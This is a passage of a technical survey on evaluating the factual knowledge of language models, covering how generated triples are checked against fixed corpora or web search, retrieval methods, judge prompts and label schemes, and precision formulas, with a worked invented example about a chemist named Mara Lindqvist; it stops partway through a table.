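An evaluator can also search the web for each triple instead of using a corpus. The GPTKB project checked its output this way, as described in the paper that introduced its method, *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024). A program sends a triple's subject and object to a search engine and takes the top five snippets, and a language model decides whether they entail the triple. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, applied a check of this kind to 1,000 random triples they had extracted from GPT-4.1. It rated 75.5% as true, 5.0% as plausible and 19.5% as false. In a manual check of 100 triples, 75% were true and 14% were false.

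The two checks found nearly the same share of true triples, but they may still have disagreed on individual triples, because opposite errors cancel out in a total. The difference in false triples may be due to chance, since a measured 14% in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 22%. The difference may also reflect the lack of a label for triples on which the snippets contain no evidence, some of which could have been labeled false.

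The search query also biases retrieval because it contains the object being checked. A search for "Mara Lindqvist 1931" favours pages that contain both the name and the year, including any that repeat the wrong year.

Live search reaches more subjects. Only 43% of the subjects in GPTKB v1.5 have a Wikidata entry, so a corpus like BeQu's, which starts from Wikipedia articles, would exclude more than half of them. But even a web search often finds little about such subjects. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues could not verify 11.3% of the subjects in their sample at all.

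The strongest argument for a fixed corpus is repeatability. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, which run many searches before they answer, replaced live search with a fixed corpus because search services change over time and do not disclose how they choose results. This makes it hard to tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a better search. Other benchmarks for such agents also use fixed corpora. *RAVine* (2025) uses about 11 million web documents with duplicates removed, and *DRBench Pro* (2026) runs part of its tests on a copy of English Wikipedia from July 2026.

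Live pages can also time out or block automated visitors. *LongSearchEval* (2026), which checks the sources that agents cite, keeps stored copies of pages and separately records cases in which every cited page was unreachable. Otherwise, a network fault would look like an unsupported claim. Reusing a fixed corpus also saves money, because the searches, which cost $55 for BeQu's corpora, don't have to be repeated for each new model.

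A fixed corpus goes out of date. If a model trained after March 2026 correctly states a recent fact, the benchmark may label it neutral or even contradictory. Giordano and Razniewski sorted 100 random subjects by how likely knowledge about them is to change. They expect no change for 46%, such as historical events and people who have died. They consider change unlikely for 29% and likely for 25%, including young public figures. They suggest restricting the benchmark to unchanging subjects if ageing becomes a problem. That would discard more than necessary, since some facts about the other subjects are also fixed, such as a young footballer's birthplace.

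Both approaches can draw on poor sources. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (Adam and Kliegr, 2024) looks for web pages that support unsourced Wikidata statements. In one example, it supports the claim that Václav Havel, the former Czech president, received the Concordia Prize with text from a birth-chart page on a horoscope site. The searches excluded Wikipedia, but the site's list of Havel's awards looks like a series of Wikidata entries. If the site copied the list from Wikidata, the check compared Wikidata with itself.

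BeQu has the same problem, because about a fifth of its web documents come from Wikipedia and Wikidata, and other sites may copy from them. If one article has a wrong birth year and nine sites repeat it, the corpus contains ten pages with that year but only one independent source.

*Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and live sources on 86 sentences from chatbot answers in which clinicians had confirmed a factual error. The judge, GPT-5.4, detected the error in 22 sentences (25.6%) when it used a fixed corpus of 30.3 million passages from medical papers, reference works and textbooks, compared with 15 (17.4%) using Google search and 13 (15.1%) using Google Scholar. The differences are small in absolute terms, but there is no sign in these results that searching the live web helps. Huang and colleagues point out that even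 hospital websites contain errors.

They also found that a corpus has to match the claims. Their medical corpus contained 90% of the evidence documents for SciFact, a collection of claims from research papers, but only 14% of those for CovidFact, whose evidence comes from web pages. The F1 score for detecting false claims was about 0.7 on SciFact and 0.5 on CovidFact, although the two collections differ in other ways.

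### From a triple to ten passages

To make each subject's corpus searchable, BeQu splits the texts at blank lines, then cuts long paragraphs into pieces of at most 500 characters without breaking words. This produces 4.64 million passages, or 464 per subject on average.

An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. BeQu uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The program converts the triple in the same way and ranks the passages by how close their vectors are to it. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

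similarity = (t · p) ÷ (|t| × |p|)

Here t is the triple's vector, p is the passage's vector, and a similarity of 1 means they point in the same direction. For example, suppose each vector has two numbers and the triple is at (4, 3). Its similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, to a passage at (3, 4) and 15/25, or 0.60, to a passage at (0, 5).

The program searches only the corpus for the triple's subject, which keeps out most text about unrelated people and places. It sends the judge the ten closest passages, about 2% of the subject's total, each tagged as coming from Wikipedia or the web.

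The program returns ten passages even when none is relevant. For (Mara Lindqvist, won, Aldén Prize), it would supply ten passages about Lindqvist's life and work. The judge would find no mention of the prize in them, which could mean either that the corpus lacks the information or that the search missed it.

Similarity search can also retrieve passages that are on the same topic as a claim but aren't evidence for or against it. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) warns that a search based only on similarity may rank irrelevant passages first. To measure how often this happens, Huang and colleagues had a language model classify 200 passages from each of four search methods. With the best method, an embedding model called Qwen3, 86% of the passages were at least partly on topic, but only 42% affirmed or contradicted the claim.

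The choice of search method can change the final score considerably. Huang and colleagues replaced MedCPT, an embedding model trained for medical searches, with Qwen3 and kept the claims, corpus and judge the same. The share of claims labelled "no evidence" fell from 26.0% to 8.0%, and the share labelled "supported" rose from 65.0% to 78.3%. In a triple check, precision would have risen by 13 points without any change in the model under test. Giordano and Razniewski saw a weaker effect when they tried an older embedding model, which found less suitable passages and led to slightly fewer entailed triples.

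An older alternative to embeddings is to match words. The standard method, BM25, ranks a passage higher if it shares words with the query, gives rare words more weight and corrects for the length of the passage. Hybrid search combines the two rankings, often with a formula called reciprocal rank fusion:

score = 1 ÷ (60 + rank by words) + 1 ÷ (60 + rank by meaning)

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared word matching, embeddings and hybrid search on 128 claims for which annotators had marked the evidence in Wikipedia. The program searched 20.8 million passages and could pass up to eight to the judge. Word matching retrieved all the evidence for 86 claims, embeddings for 111 and hybrid search for 109. When the program instead searched stores of about 50 passages, selected using the annotators' marks, hybrid search retrieved all the evidence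 for 127 claims.

BeQu has 464 passages per subject, which is much closer to the number in the small stores. But these passages are all about one subject, so the wrong ones resemble the right ones more closely than most Wikipedia passages do.

### How the search misses evidence

Suppose that the corpus on Mara Lindqvist contains an encyclopedia article with these two sentences in separate paragraphs:

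- "Mara Lindqvist (born Uppsala 1933, died 2004) was a Swedish chemist."
- "In 1962 she isolated the enzyme velase at Lund University."

Because BeQu splits texts at blank lines, the two sentences become separate passages. The first is enough to judge Lindqvist's occupation, birthplace and birth year, and it contains her name, so the search will find it easily. The triple (Mara Lindqvist, isolated, velase) depends on the second, which says "she" instead of her name. Dozens of passages that name her may be closer to the triple, so the velase sentence could easily rank 20th and never reach the judge. Precision for the six triples would then be 2/6 instead of 3/6, even though the evidence is in the corpus.

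Hybrid search would help in this case. "Velase" is so rare that the sentence would rank first by words, giving it a combined score of 1/61 + 1/80, or 0.029. A passage that ranks 10th by meaning and 30th by words scores 1/70 + 1/90, or 0.025.

Even if the program retrieves the sentence, the judge still has to determine who "she" refers to. It may be able to do this if the opening sentence is also among the ten passages, but the program selects each passage separately and may not retrieve neighbouring passages together.

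A simple way to preserve a passage's context is to add the title of its source document. Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) do this for part of their test data in *INTEGROUND*. A more thorough remedy is to rewrite each passage so that it makes sense alone. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) tested this on evidence from fact-checking articles. With rewritten evidence, the share of the right items among the top ten results more than doubled, to as much as 0.57. In the version with the best results, the language model also chose freely which evidence to extract, so rewriting may not account for the whole gain. Rewriting also brings back the danger that a model changes the facts.

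#### Names that differ or refer to several things

Even a full name may not match the name in the triple. A passage about "M. Lindqvist-Berg" might concern the same chemist after her marriage, but neither the search program nor the judge can confirm this. Adam and Kliegr tested their judge on 1,719 true biomedical triples and as many false ones, and gave it the research abstracts directly. Of the triples it accepted, 88% were true, but it accepted only 44% of the true ones. It missed some because the abstract worded the subject's name slightly differently, and it treated the two names as referring to different things.

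The opposite problem arises when several things share a name. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), a later version of the knowledge base, attaches a short description to each subject to tell them apart. In a web check, more than 90% of its triples were true, but the figure fell to 80% when the judge saw the triples without the descriptions. BeQu's separate corpora and its filter for ambiguous names reduce the risk of confusing things that share a name, but its judge receives only the triple and the passages, not a description of the subject.

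#### Evidence in several places

Checking some triples requires more than one passage. Pavlíček and colleagues illustrate this with an invented claim that the founder of a company called Acme was born in France. One passage names Mira as the founder, another gives her birthplace as Alder, and a third places Alder in France. The third passage shares only the word "France" with the claim, so a single search may well miss it.

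In one such case from BeQu, a model stated that Derozio Memorial College is in Rajarhat, a locality of Kolkata. The retrieved passages placed the college only in Kolkata, and the judge labeled the triple neutral. In 19% of its explanations for neutral labels on generated triples, the judge wrote that the passages did not explicitly state the fact. Giordano and Razniewski attribute some of these labels to the search, because the fact may appear elsewhere in the corpus, but the percentage does not show how often this happens. One way to find out is to run the procedure on triples taken from the corpus, which certainly contains evidence for them.

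Judges do not always label a claim neutral when the evidence is incomplete. Cheng and colleagues gave judges claims that required several pieces of evidence and removed some of it. GPT-4o correctly found the remaining evidence insufficient in 85.3% of cases for claims from Wikipedia, but in only 34.4% for elementary science, where a model can easily fill the gap from memory. A failed search can therefore raise precision as well as lower it.

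#### Repeated and conflicting passages

Near-duplicates waste places in the search results. If nine websites copy the opening sentence of Lindqvist's article, the original and its copies can fill all ten places for any triple that contains her name, pushing out the velase sentence even if it would otherwise have ranked second. Ru and colleagues observed a mild form of this when they let neighbouring passages overlap. The share of retrieved passages with relevant content rose from 69.3% to 71.1%, but the share of needed facts they covered hardly changed (77.8% and 78.1%). Removing duplicates before the search, as in the collection that *RAVine* uses, is therefore worthwhile.

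BeQu instructs the judge to answer neutral if the passages both support and contradict a triple. If the corpus contains both the encyclopedia article, which correctly gives a birth year of 1933, and the memorial page, which gives 1931, the judge should label 1931 neutral instead of contradictory. It should also label 1933 neutral, so a model that gives the correct year loses precision because of the memorial page's error.

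The outcome also depends on whether both passages are among the ten. If copies of the encyclopedia sentence push out the memorial page, the judge has no evidence of the conflict. The tags distinguish Wikipedia from the web, but the instructions give neither priority. Huang and colleagues handle conflicts with a fourth label, "ambiguous", which separates disputed claims from those without any evidence. Their judge gave this label to between 3.7% and 6.6% of claims, depending on the search method.

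#### Whether more passages help

Retrieving more text can recover missed evidence, and Giordano and Razniewski suggest it as one way to improve BeQu. When Ru and colleagues increased the number of passages from 5 to 20, the share of the correct answer's facts covered by the passages rose from 61.5% to 77.6%. Doubling the length of each passage from 150 to 300 tokens (roughly 600 to 1,200 characters) raised it from 70.3% to 77.6%. The gain from going beyond ten passages is probably smaller when checking a triple, because their questions called for long answers with many facts, while a triple check needs evidence for only one.

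The extra passages do not seem to affect the judge's accuracy much. When Cheng and colleagues added irrelevant passages to complete evidence, GPT-4o's accuracy changed by less than five points in either direction on each of four collections. There is less reason to search repeatedly. Pavlíček and colleagues let a model choose its own searches in the full collections, which took about 8 to 11 model calls per claim instead of one, and found no clear gain in accuracy.

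Their comparison of small and full collections also suggests that adding text can make the judge less accurate. With the full Wikipedia, accuracy fell by 19 points on one set of claims and 17 on another. Almost all of the loss came from 65 claims that annotators had marked as impossible to decide, rather than from claims with known evidence. The judge labelled 49 of the 65 correctly with the small collections, most of which contained nothing about the subject of the claim, but only 14 with the full Wikipedia. In nearly all of the new errors, it labelled the claim supported or refuted. The annotators may have overlooked some evidence, but a judge given several passages on the right subject may also treat a related fact as proof.

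## Labelling each triple as entailed, contradictory or neutral

After the search, the judge receives one triple with the passages found for it and returns one label. The judge is a language model, so the evaluator has to define the labels in a prompt, and the prompt's wording affects the result.

### The judge's instructions

BeQu uses almost the same prompt for precision and recall. To measure precision, Giordano and Razniewski ask the judge whether it can infer the triple from the retrieved passages. The judge answers that the triple is entailed, contradictory, or neutral if the passages alone don't determine whether it's true, and explains its answer. If the passages contain evidence both for and against the triple, the judge must answer neutral. To measure recall, Giordano and Razniewski replace the generated triple with a reference triple, and the passages with the full list of triples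 that the tested model produced for that subject. The possible answers and the rule about conflicting evidence stay the same.

In this prompt, only the phrase "from the passages alone", in the definition of neutral, suggests that the judge should ignore its background knowledge. Hu, Ru and colleagues explicitly tell RefChecker's judge not to use its own knowledge. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), which compares ways of verifying scientific claims, gives its judge the same instruction and also asks it to pay close attention to numbers, units, experimental conditions and qualifiers such as "approximately".

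*LLMpedia* (2026), a project that writes out a language model's encyclopedic knowledge and checks it, adds the rule that if the evidence doesn't mention something, the verdict must be "insufficient", never "refuted". For example, a claim that something was founded in 1850 is refuted only if the evidence gives a different date, such as 1920. Without this rule, according to *LLMpedia*, a judge confuses missing evidence with contrary evidence and reports too many false claims. The rule is too strict when the evidence is a complete list. If a passage named every winner of a prize and Mara Lindqvist was not among them, most readers would conclude that she never won it, but a judge that applied the rule literally would answer "insufficient".

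For the six triples about Lindqvist, suppose that the search has found both sentences of the encyclopedia article and that the memorial page with the wrong birth year is not in the corpus. A careful judge would then give these labels:

| Generated triple | What the passages contain | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (Mara Lindqvist, occupation, chemist) | She was a Swedish chemist | Entailed |
| (Mara Lindqvist, born in, Uppsala) | She was born in Uppsala | Entailed |
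| (Mara Lindqvist, year of birth, 1931) | She was born in 1933 | Contradictory |
| (Mara Lindqvist, isolated, velase) | "She" isolated velase in 1962 | Entailed |
| (Mara Lindqvist, won, Aldén Prize) | Nothing about a prize | Neutral |
| (Mara Lindqvist's Aldén Prize, year, 1970) | Nothing about a prize | Neutral |

### Why two labels are not enough

A judge limited to "supported" and "unsupported" would give the birth year and the prize the same label. But the evaluator knows much more about the birth year, because a specific sentence in the corpus contradicts it. In BeQu, for example, one model gave the cinematographer Robbie Ryan's birth year as 1977, while Wikipedia gives 1970, and anyone can check the two dates. A contradictory label is strong evidence that the model made an error, but not proof, since the passage may be wrong or about someone else with the same name.

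A neutral label has several possible causes. The model may have invented the fact, the corpus may lack a page that mentions it, or the search may have missed the page. The judge may also have rejected a supporting page because its wording was too different from the triple's. The label is the same in every case, so an evaluator has to search further to find out which of these happened.

Reporting contradictory and neutral triples separately can also reveal differences that precision does not show, because precision counts both as not entailed. The corpus entailed 53% of Llama 4 Scout's triples about organizations and the same share of its triples about scientific concepts, but it contradicted 14% of those about organizations and 24% of those about scientific concepts. The model made more demonstrable errors about scientific concepts, while more of its failures on organizations were claims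 that the judge could not settle.

### When the passages disagree

If the memorial page is in the corpus after all, and the search retrieves both it and the encyclopedia article, the judge has one passage for each birth year. The labels then depend on the evaluator's rule for conflicts:

| Rule | Born in 1931 | Born in 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| A conflict means neutral (BeQu) | Neutral | Neutral |
| One supporting passage is enough (RefChecker) | Entailed | Entailed |
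| The encyclopedia takes priority | Contradictory | Entailed |
| Conflicts get a fourth label | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |

Hu, Ru and colleagues' rule makes sense when the tested model was given the passages and the evaluator wants to know whether its output is faithful to them. A model that repeats one of its sources has not made anything up. But the rule is too lenient as a test of factuality, because it can accept two birth years for one person. It also becomes more lenient as the corpus grows, since any given mistake is more likely to appear somewhere in it.

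BeQu's stricter rule credits neither year. Giving priority to the better source would produce the correct labels here, but it is hard to decide in advance which source is better. Wikipedia can be wrong where a specialist site is right, and ranking Wikipedia above the web would not help when two web pages disagree.

A fourth label for disputed triples avoids having to choose among the other three, and still records that the corpus contains relevant evidence. When Huang and colleagues used such a label, it applied to only a few percent of claims. The evaluator could then calculate precision with and without counting disputed triples as entailed, and report the difference. For a benchmark like BeQu, this seems better than labelling them neutral, and it requires only one more option in the prompt.

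### Small classifiers and general language models

The judge can be a general language model or a smaller model called an entailment classifier. Researchers have long trained these classifiers solely to compare two texts and choose a label. For RefChecker, Hu, Ru and colleagues made an early comparison of the two kinds in 2024, testing them on about 11,000 triples that six experts had labelled by hand. Two annotators labelled 23% of the triples independently and agreed on 95% of those. Macro-F1 reveals poor performance on the rarer labels, which accuracy can hide.

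| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (small classifier) | 78.9 | 59.5 |
| RoBERTa-NLI (small classifier) | 76.6 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4 | 74.8 | 59.8 |
| Claude 2 | 52.0 | 36.6 |
| Mistral 7B, prompted without examples | 69.4 | 46.6 |
| Mistral 7B with an added classifier | 81.3 | 60.8 |

AlignScore, with about 356 million parameters, did as well as GPT-4. Hu, Ru and colleagues got the best result with a hybrid, feeding the internal states of the language model Mistral 7B into a small classifier trained on entailment data. Those internal states evidently contained information about entailment that was poorly reflected in Mistral's answers to prompts.

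More recent language models have outperformed the small model MiniCheck. *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) compared MiniCheck with eight language models on three collections of machine-written claims. MiniCheck's accuracy was 60.2%, 55.6% and 66.2%, while the weakest language model on each collection, with a plain prompt, reached 66.6%, 77.6% and 70.2%.

Small classifiers also handle long evidence poorly. Hu, Ru and colleagues had to split long references into pieces of around 200 tokens and combine the labels. BeQu's ten passages total up to 5,000 characters, or roughly 1,250 tokens, so such a classifier would have to process them in about seven pieces. One piece might then contain "she isolated the enzyme velase" without the sentence that identifies "she", and the classifier might label the triple neutral.

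The same weakness appears when a claim's support is spread over several sentences. Cheng and colleagues gave judges complete evidence for claims from Wikipedia that no single sentence could support. A large entailment classifier recognized 45.6% of the claims as supported, compared with 68.4% for GPT-4o. On MuSiQue, a collection that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, the classifier recognized 43.6% and GPT-4o recognized 48.0%. Adding irrelevant paragraphs reduced the classifier's figure to 26.6% but hardly affected GPT-4o's.

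The classifier's caution is useful when evidence is missing. When Cheng and colleagues removed some of the evidence for the Wikipedia claims, the classifier correctly rejected 97.5% of them, more than GPT-4o did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model, was about as cautious. It judged 44.2% of claims correctly with complete evidence and 97.2% with incomplete evidence. Caution therefore depends on more than whether the judge is a general model or a dedicated classifier.

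Classifiers need less compute than language-model judges, but this matters less than it once did. BeQu's main ranking needed 200,000 labels (20 models, five runs each and 2,000 triples per run). Its judge, a medium-sized language model on local hardware, took 1 to 1.5 hours per 2,000 labels, or about two seconds each. Labelling them all in sequence would have taken 100 to 150 hours, but Giordano and Razniewski ran several evaluations in parallel.

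### Judges that answer from memory

The most serious error in checking triples is for the judge to rely on what it learned in training instead of the evidence. It may then accept a claim that the passages don't support, or reject one because it conflicts with the training data.

In RefChecker's evaluation, human annotators labelled 2,622 triples neutral, and Claude 2 agreed on only 226 of them, or 8.6%. It labelled 1,830 contradictory and 566 entailed. A judge that picked labels at random would have been right about a third of the time. Hu, Ru and colleagues attribute the errors to Claude 2's bias towards its own knowledge, even though the prompt included an instruction not to use that knowledge.

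To test this explanation, they masked the part of the evidence that concerned each triple, so that the correct label was always neutral. When the evidence was a short, relevant text, GPT-4 answered neutral for 53% of the triples from one set of answers and Claude 2 for 11%. When the evidence was a set of retrieved web documents, the shares were 28% and 9%. Not all of the wrong labels came from memory. Another model did the masking and may have left clues, and RoBERTa-NLI, a small classifier with much less knowledge to draw on, answered neutral for only 54% with the short texts. But it answered neutral for 80% with the web documents, and the gap between it and the language models there is harder to explain without memory.

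Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that judge models from 2024 still had this problem. When the evidence for elementary-science claims was incomplete, GPT-4o was right only about a third of the time, Claude 3 Sonnet 16.8% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.9%. The entailment classifier was right 83.5% of the time. The effect was weaker in the other three collections.

#### Evidence that contradicts the judge's beliefs

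Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested what happens when the evidence contradicts what the judge believes. They gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. If the candidate matched the new reference, the judge was supposed to accept it. Guessing would give 50%. These are the results for four judges on science questions:

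| Judge | Accuracy with original reference (%) | Accuracy with replaced reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

The judges' most common error was rejecting a candidate that matched the replaced reference. Their accuracy hardly fell when the new reference matched a false answer they had learned, so they could follow the procedure and failed mainly when the reference conflicted with what they had learned. Detailed instructions, worked examples and requests to reason step by step did not solve the problem. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that forbidding outside knowledge in the prompt will stop a judge from using it.

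Lee and colleagues describe the weakness as general and find that larger models are not reliably better, but some newer judges did much better in their tests. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of their four collections. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost much less than the other version, which is the same size. This suggests that training models to reason before they answer helps, even if asking an ordinary model to do so does not.

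#### Evidence that disappears

For a triple check, missing evidence is a more common problem than evidence the judge disbelieves. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, ask a judge for a label and the sentences that justify it. They delete those sentences, ask again, and repeat this several times. Once the supporting evidence is gone, the judge should answer that it does not have enough information. They measure its immediate response as

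sensitivity = 1 − accuracy after the first deletion ÷ accuracy before it

where accuracy always refers to the original correct label. If a judge gives that label for 80% of claims at first and for 32% after the deletion, its sensitivity is 1 − 0.32/0.80, or 0.60. A judge that depended entirely on the deleted sentences would score 1.

Deng and colleagues repeatedly deleted the evidence that judges cited, and found that for some claims the judges kept answering "support" or "refute" after every deletion. For example, when they deleted the sentence supporting the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, Llama 3 8B kept its label and cited an irrelevant sentence instead. Keeping a label after one deletion may be legitimate, because another sentence can support the same claim, but this becomes less likely with each round. Their plotted results come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model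 from 2024, so they may exaggerate the problem for stronger judges.

One way to make a judge depend more on the evidence is to train it on pairs of examples. In each pair, one example has the full text and the correct label, and the other has the same text without the supporting sentences and the label "not enough information". Judges trained this way depended more on the evidence than judges trained only on complete examples.

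#### How memory could change the prize triples

The two triples about the Aldén Prize should be labelled neutral because the passages do not mention a prize. A judge that has never encountered an Aldén Prize might treat it as nonexistent and label both triples contradictory, the kind of mistake Claude 2 often made. Precision would stay at 3/6, but the number of apparent errors would rise from one to three.

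The judge might instead have learned the same false association as the tested model, which is plausible if both trained on the same web pages. It would then label both triples entailed, and precision would rise to 5/6, or 0.83, without new evidence. Both labels would probably change together, because Lindqvist winning the prize in 1970 implies that Lindqvist won it.

### How BeQu chose its judge

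Giordano and Razniewski tried seven language models as judges: GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, MiniMax M3, GLM 5.3 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 27B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. They chose Gemma. It was among the models that agreed most often with human labels (80% of the time), and it was comparatively small and cheap. It also agreed well with the other six candidates, with an average kappa of 0.721. Kappa measures how often two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

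kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if two judges give the same label to 84% of triples and would agree on 43% by chance, kappa is 0.41/0.57, or 0.72.

Agreement among language models is weaker evidence than agreement with people. If all seven fill gaps from similar training data, they will make the same mistakes and still agree. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested Gemma 4, so their results do not show how strongly it relies on memory.

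Using Gemma 4 as the judge has two advantages. Its weights are public, so other researchers can run the same judge even if commercial models change or disappear. It is also not among the 20 models that BeQu ranks, so no model grades its own output, as GPT-OSS-120B would have done if it had been the judge.

### Combining several pieces of evidence

BeQu's judge reads ten passages and gives one label in a single step. Researchers have tried to make this step more systematic, either by calculating with probabilities outside the language model or by specifying how the model should reason.

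#### FactReasoner

*FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model only to compare pairs of texts. For each pair, the model estimates whether one text entails or contradicts the other and how probable that relation is. A separate program combines these estimates with an initial probability for each text to calculate how probable each claim is given all the passages. Claims start at 0.5, because nothing is known about them yet, and passages start at 0.99, or lower if their source is less reliable. The program counts a claim as supported if its final probability is above 0.5.

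In one example, one passage entails a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. If both passages are certainly true, the weight for the claim being true is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08, and the weight for it being false is 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. The claim's probability is therefore 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 0.31. Allowing for a 1% chance that each passage is wrong raises it to 0.32. A third passage, which doesn't address the claim, then contradicts the second. This weakens the evidence against the claim and raises its probability to 0.59.

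This gives another way to handle Lindqvist's two birth years. Suppose the encyclopedia entails 1933 and contradicts 1931, and the memorial page does the reverse, each with a probability of 0.9. If both sources start at 0.99, each year gets a probability of 0.50, which matches BeQu's neutral label. If the memorial page starts at 0.60 instead, 1933 rises to 0.80 and 1931 falls to 0.20. The evaluator still has to decide how much to trust each source, but that trust can be partial.

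Marinescu and colleagues tested the method on 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels for every claim. They compared three versions with the *FActScore* method, using Llama 3.1 70B throughout:

| Method | What it compares | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| *FActScore* prompt | Each claim with its own passages, in one prompt | 0.73 |
| FactReasoner 1 | Each claim with each of its own passages | 0.71 |
| FactReasoner 2 | Each claim with the passages found for any claim | 0.83 |
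| FactReasoner 3 | As version 2, and passages with one another | 0.83 |

The improvement seems to come from letting each claim draw on passages that the search found for other claims, rather than from the probabilistic reasoning that Marinescu and colleagues credit. In their table, the probabilistic method did slightly worse than an ordinary prompt when both used the same passages, and the gain came when claims shared passages. Comparing passages with one another added nothing, mostly because the passages tended to agree. An ordinary judge might therefore get much of the same benefit from the shared passages, but the table does not include that comparison.

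Results also depend on the language model that compares the texts. When Marinescu and colleagues replaced Llama with a small entailment classifier, the F1 of version 2 fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The classifier labelled an average of 16 claims per biography as contradicted, compared with 2 for Llama.

For six triples and 30 different passages, an ordinary judge needs 6 prompts. Version 2 needs 180 (6 × 30), and version 3 needs up to 900 more (30 × 30), for a maximum of 1,080. For a benchmark with hundreds of thousands of labels, version 3 would be hard to justify unless the corpus contained many conflicts.

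#### CLATTER

Eliav and colleagues have one language model do the whole task, but tell it which steps to follow. The model splits a claim into smaller claims, looks in the source for a sentence that supports or refutes each one, and labels it entailed, contradictory or neutral. It accepts the full claim only if all the parts are entailed. Across four reasoning models and three collections of claims, these instructions raised average accuracy by 3.76 points over a plain prompt. The largest average gain was 5.7 points, for QwQ-32B-Preview, and the smallest was 1.0, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ordinary language models gained about half as much on average and did worse on summaries of interviews and other dialogue.

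The first step, splitting claims, adds little to a triple check because a triple is already a small claim. It also contributed little in Eliav and colleagues' own tests, which added the steps one at a time for eight models, with 100 examples from each collection. Average accuracy was 74.1% with a plain prompt and 73.3% when the models only split the claims. It rose to 75.0% when they also had to distinguish neutral from contradictory, and to 76.4% when they also had to find evidence. Eliav and colleagues suggest that separating neutral from contradictory makes a model examine the source more closely, which would be another reason to use three labels.

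They also read some of the models' reasoning by hand. With a plain prompt, DeepSeek-R1 identified the right evidence, or correctly found none, for 72% of the smaller claims. With the CLATTER instructions, it did so for 97%, and the share it labelled correctly rose from 85% to 90%. However, the instructions make the model write considerably more text for each decision, which raises the cost.

BeQu already requires an explanation from its judge, so also requiring a quoted sentence from the passages before the label would be a small change. In the Aldén Prize example, the passages contain no relevant sentence to quote. A program could confirm that a quoted sentence occurs in the passages, but a judge can quote a real sentence that has no bearing on the claim, as the Queen example shows. Someone would still have to check a sample of the quotations for relevance.

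## Precision: how much of what the model said is supported

The judge labelled three of Mara Lindqvist's six triples entailed, one contradictory and two neutral. An evaluator can use these counts (E, C and N) to calculate at least three scores, which differ in how they treat the neutral triples.

| Score | Formula | Lindqvist | Neutral triples count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | E ÷ (E + C + N) | 3/6, or 0.50 | Failures |
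| Precision on settled triples | E ÷ (E + C) | 3/4, or 0.75 | Nothing; the formula leaves them out |
| Contradiction rate | C ÷ (E + C + N) | 1/6, or 0.17 | Harmless |

BeQu uses the first formula. As an estimate of how much of the output is true, it treats every neutral triple as false. The second formula treats neutral triples as true at the same rate as triples that the corpus supports or contradicts. That is doubtful, because few pages deny an invented fact. A model with one supported triple and 99 inventions that no page mentions would score 1.0 on the second formula. The 2019 filter of Goodrich and colleagues had the same weakness. The same model would have a contradiction rate of 0, because the third formula treats every neutral triple as true.

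One minus precision is therefore an upper limit on the rate of false statements. If the corpus and the labels are correct, the false share lies between C ÷ (E + C + N) and (C + N) ÷ (E + C + N), or between 1/6 and 3/6 for Lindqvist. The range can be wide. Giordano and Razniewski report that, across the 20 models in BeQu's main ranking, the judge labelled 11.5% of the sampled triples contradictory and 24.2% neutral, which puts the false share between 11.5% and 35.7%.

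Neutral triples also make precision depend on the corpus. Suppose the evaluator adds the passage "Lindqvist received the Aldén Prize in 1970". Both prize triples become entailed, and precision rises from 3/6 to 5/6, though the model's output hasn't changed. Precision on settled triples rises from 3/4 to 5/6, and the contradiction rate stays at 1/6. If the new passage instead named someone else as the only winner in 1970, the triple that gives the year would become contradictory. Precision would stay at 3/6, and the contradiction rate would rise to 2/6.

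Even with one corpus, the formula can decide which model comes out ahead. In one BeQu experiment, the prompt suggested 100 to 200 facts for popular subjects and 10 to 20 for obscure ones:

| Model | Entailed | Neutral | Contradictory | Precision on settled triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 52.2% | 24.8% | 23.0% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 49.4% | 36.9% | 13.7% | 78.3% |

Llama 4 Scout has slightly higher precision, but the margin is small enough to be chance. When the neutral triples, which the judge could not settle, are excluded, DeepSeek V3.2 leads by nine points, too much to be chance. DeepSeek's output contained fewer demonstrable errors but many more neutral triples, so which model is better depends on how much those triples should count. No formula can determine that, but an evaluator who publishes the supported, contradicted and neutral shares lets readers choose their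 own weighting.

### Pooling triples or averaging by subject

A benchmark covers many subjects, and there are two ways to combine them. Pooling divides all entailed triples by all triples. Averaging by subject calculates precision for each subject first and then takes the mean. Suppose two models list what they know about a famous singer and about Lindqvist:

| Model | Singer | Lindqvist | Pooled | Averaged by subject |
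|---|---|---|---|---|
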